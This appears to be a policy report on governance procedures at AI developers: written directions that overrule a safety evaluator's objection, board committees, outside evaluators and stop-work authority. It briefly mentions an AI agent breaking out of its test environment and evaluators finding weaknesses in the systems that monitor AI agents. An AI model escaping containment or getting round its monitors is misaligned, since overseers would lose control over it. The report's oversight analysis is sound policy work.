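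The law gives reporting officers some protection. A report to the NCA under the act doesn't breach the bank's duty of confidence to its customers, and Britain's whistleblowing law may protect a confidential report to the FCA. A bank must also notify the FCA when a senior manager leaves, so it can't remove an inconvenient one without the regulator knowing. But no rule explicitly protects reporting officers from dismissal for doing their job, as European law does for data protection officers.

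### Banks that use AI

The FCA applies its existing rules, including the Senior Managers Regime, to financial firms' use of AI instead of writing special ones, and it has no separate senior manager post for AI. The person responsible depends on what the system does. The executive in charge of technology normally answers for how it runs, the chief risk officer for the risk controls around it, and the reporting officer for the oversight of a system that screens payments for money laundering. The Prudential Regulation Authority also expects larger banks to make a senior manager responsible for model risk, which can include the risks of AI models.

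Suppose a bank buys an AI tool to flag suspicious payments, and the tool turns out to cover only one of the bank's two payment systems, as Smith's daily reports did. The reporting officer couldn't defend herself just by saying that the supplier had promised full coverage. She would probably need to show that she had checked which payments went into the tool, tested it on known suspicious cases and told management about any gaps.

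It is still unclear how much checking is enough, especially if the supplier won't explain how its model works. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance senior managers need before they rely on AI. It is unconfirmed whether the FCA has done so.

These rules cover people who use a model in a financial firm, but not those who built or tested it. If a bank relies on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the bank's senior manager can be fined for failing to check it. The developer's evaluator who tested the model needs no FCA approval and has no statement of responsibilities, and the Senior Managers Regime wouldn't penalise her for failing to report that a test was never run.

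## How a written-direction procedure could work in an AI developer

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to give AI safety officers the duties of a British accounting officer. The procedure below was therefore constructed for this report, partly from several existing proposals.

Caputo (2024) points out in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that OpenAI's board relied on the company's Safety Advisory Group to learn of dangers. However, OpenAI's leadership chose the group's members, and its framework did not protect them from removal. To make them more independent, he proposes that the board ratify their appointments, that the company protect them from removal, and that their funding not depend on the company's growth. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a hypothetical American government project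 to build AI that matches people at every cognitive task. She recommends a dissent channel that must resolve safety concerns, not just record them, with a surrogate to argue the case so that the dissenter can stay anonymous.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is stricter. It would require a developer to halt development or deployment while the adequacy of a safeguard was in dispute. An evaluator who could start such a dispute would have something close to a veto.

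None of these proposals appears to make the executive who overrules an objection sign for the decision. The British procedure would add that.

### A company counterpart for each role

| British procedure | Closest counterpart in an AI developer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting officer | Head of evaluations | An appointing body outside the company |
| Four standards in a Treasury handbook | The law, the safety framework and the test plan | A handbook that the company can't rewrite |
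| Minister who signs the direction | Chief executive | Accountability to voters |
| Comptroller and Auditor General | Board safety committee, plus a regulator or attorney general | An outside body that must examine each case |
| Public Accounts Committee | Published risk reports and occasional legislative hearings | A regular forum that questions both people |

The head of evaluations suits the objector's role because she runs the tests and, unlike Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, doesn't approve launches. Her standards could be these:

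1. Legality: the release complies with the law and the company's published safety framework.
2. Candour: what the company tells the board, regulators and the public about the model's risks is true and not misleading.
3. Evidence: the planned tests ran, and the results support the company's claims about the risks.
4. Readiness: the safeguards and monitoring that those claims rely on will work on launch day.

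This list has no equivalent of value for money. The chief executive, the board or a legislature should decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and an evaluator has no special authority to do so.

The outside recipient is the hardest role to fill. In the United States the obvious candidate is a state attorney general. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, reports that attorneys general secured commitments from the company on its safety decisions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 and cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. But executives write less candidly to someone who may sue them, and their lawyers may urge the officer to put nothing on paper. The Comptroller and Auditor General poses less of this problem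 because the office audits departments and doesn't prosecute them.

ARI's blueprint proposes a federal team to examine developers continuously, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. That team would be a better recipient, but Congress has not created it. A developer that adopted the procedure voluntarily in December 2026 would have to choose a prosecutor, the EU's AI Office or an outside evaluator under contract.

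### From objection to launch in seven days

Suppose a developer's board has adopted the procedure and named the head of evaluations as the objecting officer. A week before launch, the chief executive cuts the planned biological-risk tests from five to three. The company never promised to run the other two, and its risk report will state accurately which tests ran, so the release is probably lawful.

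She has until Thursday evening to object. She writes that the release fails the evidence standard. The risk report will claim that the model gives novices little help with biological weapons, but the trial that would have measured this did not run. She adds that the three finished tests found nothing alarming and that she would put the chance of a catastrophe at roughly 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. She also notes that the company's biologist thinks three tests are enough, and attaches his reasons.

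She must also say what would satisfy her. Outsiders need four days to attack the safeguards, and the novice trial takes three weeks. She offers to withdraw the objection if the company runs the attack now and restricts the model to vetted customers until the trial ends.

The chief executive has until Friday evening to delay the launch, accept her compromise or sign a direction. The launch can't go ahead until he answers, because a rule that treated silence as consent would let him override her objection by ignoring it.

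He can't have a deputy sign for him. Suppose he writes that a competitor is about to release a similar model, that he accepts the biologist's view, and that he directs the release on three tests. That evening the company secretary, who handles the board's papers, sends the note and the direction to the board's safety committee and the outside body. Both have Monday and Tuesday to respond, which is enough time to read a few pages and phone two people but not to repeat a test. The committee can reverse the decision. The outside body can question either person and use its existing powers.

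If neither intervenes, she certifies the three tests and helps with the launch on Wednesday. Complying is defensible here because she has deceived nobody, a competent colleague disagrees with her, and the people who could stop the release know what she knows.

The direction covers only the facts he had when he signed it. The novice trial continues until about two weeks after launch. If novices with the model did far better than novices without it, he would have to restrict the model or sign a second direction knowing that result, which would be much harder.

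Within three months the company publishes a summary of the objection, his reasons and the trial result, and the board committee questions them both. He is responsible for the launch, and she for the accuracy of her note. A reassuring trial result wouldn't make her objection wrong, because she had said that evidence was missing, not that the model was dangerous. If she had kept quiet, the test log would show two blank lines and the file would contain no objection. The board could then remove her from the post for failing in her duty, though no outside body like the Public Accounts Committee would question her.

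### A release that breaks the safety framework

If the company has promised in its framework to run a novice trial before every release, launching without one violates SB 53. A direction from the chief executive can't make the launch legal, just as a minister's direction can't make illegal spending legal. The chief executive can run the trial or change the framework, but the procedure should require him to publish any change before the launch, rather than within the 30 days that SB 53 allows.

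Until the chief executive does one or the other, the head of evaluations should refuse in writing to take part and tell the board committee. A breach brings a civil penalty, not prison, so the chief executive may see it as an acceptable cost to the company. But a public promise is worth little if one executive can cancel it with a private letter, so the German exception for minor offences is a good model.

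Whether a release would breach the framework will often be arguable, for example if the framework promises only "appropriate" testing. The committee should then choose an outside lawyer and get their opinion before launch. If the lawyer thinks the release is probably lawful, the direction is valid and the safety employee can defend complying with it. If she still refuses, California law may not protect her.

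Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, an outline for legislation, would give developers 30 days to cure a violation. A company might then launch before finishing the trial, complete it within the month and perhaps avoid a penalty. A right to cure is sensible for a document that a company publishes late, but a safety test is supposed to inform the decision to launch.

### A false statement to a regulator

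Suppose California's Office of Emergency Services asks which biological tests the company ran, and the chief executive tells the head of evaluations to answer, falsely, that all five are complete. The head of evaluations' only defensible option is to refuse, because nobody else at the company can take over responsibility for a lie that she signs. Signing under written protest would make her position worse, since the protest would prove that she knew the statement was false.

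She should refuse in writing and tell the board committee the same day. If the company sends the false answer under someone else's name, she should probably have a duty to correct it with the regulator. The procedure mostly avoids requiring external reports like this one, but the usual objections are weak here because the test log establishes the facts and the correction goes to the body that the company deceived, not to a newspaper. A legislature should still impose the duty only if it also protects her when she carries it out.

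A more careful chief executive might ask her to write that "biological testing is complete" under the shortened plan. That is arguably true, but an official who had seen the original plan would think all five tests had run. A direction can't authorise a misleading answer either. One sentence naming the three tests that ran would solve the problem.

### What a hostile chief executive could do

The chief executive could dismiss her on Thursday night. To prevent this, the procedure should let only the board remove her and require the board to send its reasons to the outside body. Her objection should also remain in force if she leaves, with her deputy taking it over and the launch staying on hold, so that dismissing her that week would gain the chief executive very little.

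A dispute at OpenAI suggests that a procedure should also list in advance who may receive an objection and which documents may go with it, so that a company can't describe an authorised report as a leak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe it dismissed them for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

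If a chief executive can outlast the directors, the officer cannot rely on the board for protection and needs protection in a statute. Caputo recalls that OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and that within days he had returned and that board had been replaced.

He could also appoint a compliant officer, give her too few staff and blame her when something goes wrong, as happened in part at Sonali Bank. Her duty should therefore cover only what she controls, and she should be able to object because her team lacks staff or computing power. Whenever she does not object to a launch, he should sign a statement that her team received what it asked for, or list what it did not receive.

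Or he could sign every direction. If she objected to all twelve releases in a year, he might spend five minutes on each. She would have the same reason as British bank officers to report too much. Requiring her to identify the standard that was not met and propose a remedy would discourage idle objections. The committee should also compare each year's objections with the results of the missing tests once they are run, and internal auditors should check some launches that drew no objections. If eight objections concern the same unfinished test, the committee should change the schedule.

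### Disputed standards, secrets and haste

Critics could say the officer has no agreed safety standard to apply. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the test's settings.

Even a company's own threshold can be hard to apply. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had apparently crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. Someone who thought the true figure was near the lower end of the range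 might honestly disagree.

A written-direction procedure can work without settling such disputes. It requires one person to state which reading of the evidence she relies on, and another to take responsibility in writing for acting on a different one. British accounting officers already follow this procedure for forecasts of value for money. The objection would be much stronger against a veto, because a veto would make one evaluator's reading the company's decision.

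Trade secrets are a more practical difficulty. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's report before publication. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). An objection that described how to strip a model's safeguards would raise the same concerns. The board committee and the outside body should therefore get the full text, and the public should get a summary.

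Apollo Research, another evaluator, agreed a useful rule on redactions with OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. An officer employed by the company would need the outside body to enforce a similar rule.

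The chief executive should be able to give an oral direction when there is a real reason to hurry, such as a release that fixes a flaw criminals are already exploiting. A competitor's launch date shouldn't qualify, because urgency can also be a pretext. The chief executive would confirm the direction in writing the next day, when the board and the outside body would also get the papers.

### Helping with the launch after a direction

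An evaluator who helps release a model that later contributes to an epidemic has helped to cause deaths, even if her chief executive signed a written direction, whereas a permanent secretary who carries out a wasteful scheme has helped to waste money. On Davis's complicity account, the evaluator might still owe the public a warning. A chief executive also has a weaker claim to obedience than a minister, since most of the people at risk from a model can't vote him out.

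This is a good reason to depart from the British rule. After a valid direction, she should be free to comply or to step aside without punishment, as long as she hands over her results. Anyone who took her place would have to read her objection first. If nobody competent agreed to finish the work, the launch would stall. That would give the safety team a collective veto, and the board would need to find out why so many had refused.

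Whether she should help also depends on how likely she thinks a catastrophe is. If she puts the chance at 1 in 2,000 and a respected colleague disagrees with her, helping with the launch seems reasonable. If she puts it at 1 in 5, a signed letter could hardly make her help acceptable, even if the release broke no law.

### Whether signing changes conduct

The procedure assumes that people act differently when they put their own name to a decision. Auditing offers some evidence. British audit reports used to carry only the audit firm's signature, but for financial years beginning on or after April 6, 2008, the law required the partner who led the audit to sign in their own name as well.

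*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Joseph Carcello and Chan Li, 2013) compared British companies' accounts from before and after the signature became mandatory, and used companies elsewhere to allow for wider trends. Unexplained adjustments to profits, which can be a sign that managers are manipulating the figures, became smaller after the requirement took effect. Companies were also less likely to reach an earnings threshold. Auditors qualified more of their reports, share prices reflected reported earnings more closely, and audit fees rose.

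These results suggest that the signature made audits better and more expensive. But they are all indirect signs of quality, and the rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful. Comparing the companies with ones abroad can't fully remove that problem, because the crisis affected countries differently.

Later studies are less encouraging. *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) found no clear improvement after the Netherlands introduced a similar rule. Audit firms in the United States have had to name the partner in a separate filing since 2017, and *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) found little sign that this improved audits.

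The audit partners in the British study signed for their own work, but a chief executive who signs a direction is overruling someone else's. The study therefore supports having the head of evaluations sign the test certificate in her own name more than it supports having the chief executive sign a direction. It also doesn't show whether a named person would resist an order, because the partners' clients couldn't give them orders.

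### Stop-work authority

A procedure with two-day deadlines is too slow for an engineer who sees an AI agent break out of its test environment. Some dangerous industries let any worker stop a job. American rules for offshore oil and gas, adopted in 2013, require operators to give everyone on site the authority to stop work that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Others on site must comply immediately, and work resumes when the person with ultimate authority there decides that the danger has passed.

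An AI developer could apply this to training runs and internal agents. Stopping them usually does less harm than a mistaken release, since engineers can normally restart a training run from a saved copy. It would work less well for launches, because the harm from a release may be months away and a junior employee could block a product by calling the danger imminent.

Giving staff permission to stop work also doesn't ensure that they will. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had stop-work authority before the 2010 blowout. Federal investigators listed the failure to stop work after repeated warnings among the causes.

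Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting technical staff trigger emergency pauses, but only in her hypothetical government project. As of December 2026, neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published framework appears to give every employee this authority.

### Embedded outside evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer, so they can find problems that no employee reports. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2026 pilot in which one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The paper recommends that each developer make a senior employee formally accountable for responding to evaluators' findings, refer serious or unresolved concerns to the board, and publish which recommendations it intends to adopt. This resembles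 the written direction, but no executive would have to sign a decision to reject a particular warning before a launch.

By December both companies had started. Anthropic was giving employee-like access to a METR team of six, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. In that article, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will struggle just to read everything. Anthropic had also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. Accenture therefore has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

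OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Altman had promised employee-like access, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve the evaluators' team members and choose which staff they interview. If OpenAI didn't choose its head of evaluations for an interview, the evaluators might never learn that she had objected. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

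Evaluators and an objecting officer would help each other, because the officer knows which tests the company cancelled and the evaluators don't depend on its chief executive for promotion. A developer could add evaluators to the list of people who receive the officer's objections, which would also reduce the risk of dismissals like those that Balesni and Korbak dispute.

### A named responsible officer

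Anthropic's outline for legislation and ARI's blueprint would both require each developer to name an officer responsible for its safety framework, so the public and regulators would know whom to question. Anthropic's outline would also require the company to certify its compliance publicly and would ban intentionally false or materially misleading statements about it. But because the certification would come from the company, the officer might not have to sign anything.

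Appointing an officer to oversee safety doesn't give that person a way to object. Without a procedure for objecting, the company may mainly gain someone to blame. Microsoft has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, who reviews changes to its safety practices before the company adopts them. But Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft's framework 0% for escalation procedures after incidents, because they found none in it.

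Congress had not enacted either proposal by December 2026. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Officer under its own policy, which it can change.

### The auditor and board committee in the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on AI safety. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers:

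1. internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator; and
4. an independent committee of the board, which hears from the internal teams and the auditors and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

The committee could fill one of the gaps in the mapping, because it would give every signatory a group of directors whose job is to hear bad news about safety. The external auditor could check whether an objection had reached them. But none of the four layers requires a named employee to object, or an executive to sign a decision to overrule an objection. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a testing method, so each company can choose an auditor it likes.

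The signatories were still carrying out the accord in December. After a December 3 meeting, the White House announced that they had agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies would only "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, so a developer would not break any law by missing these dates.
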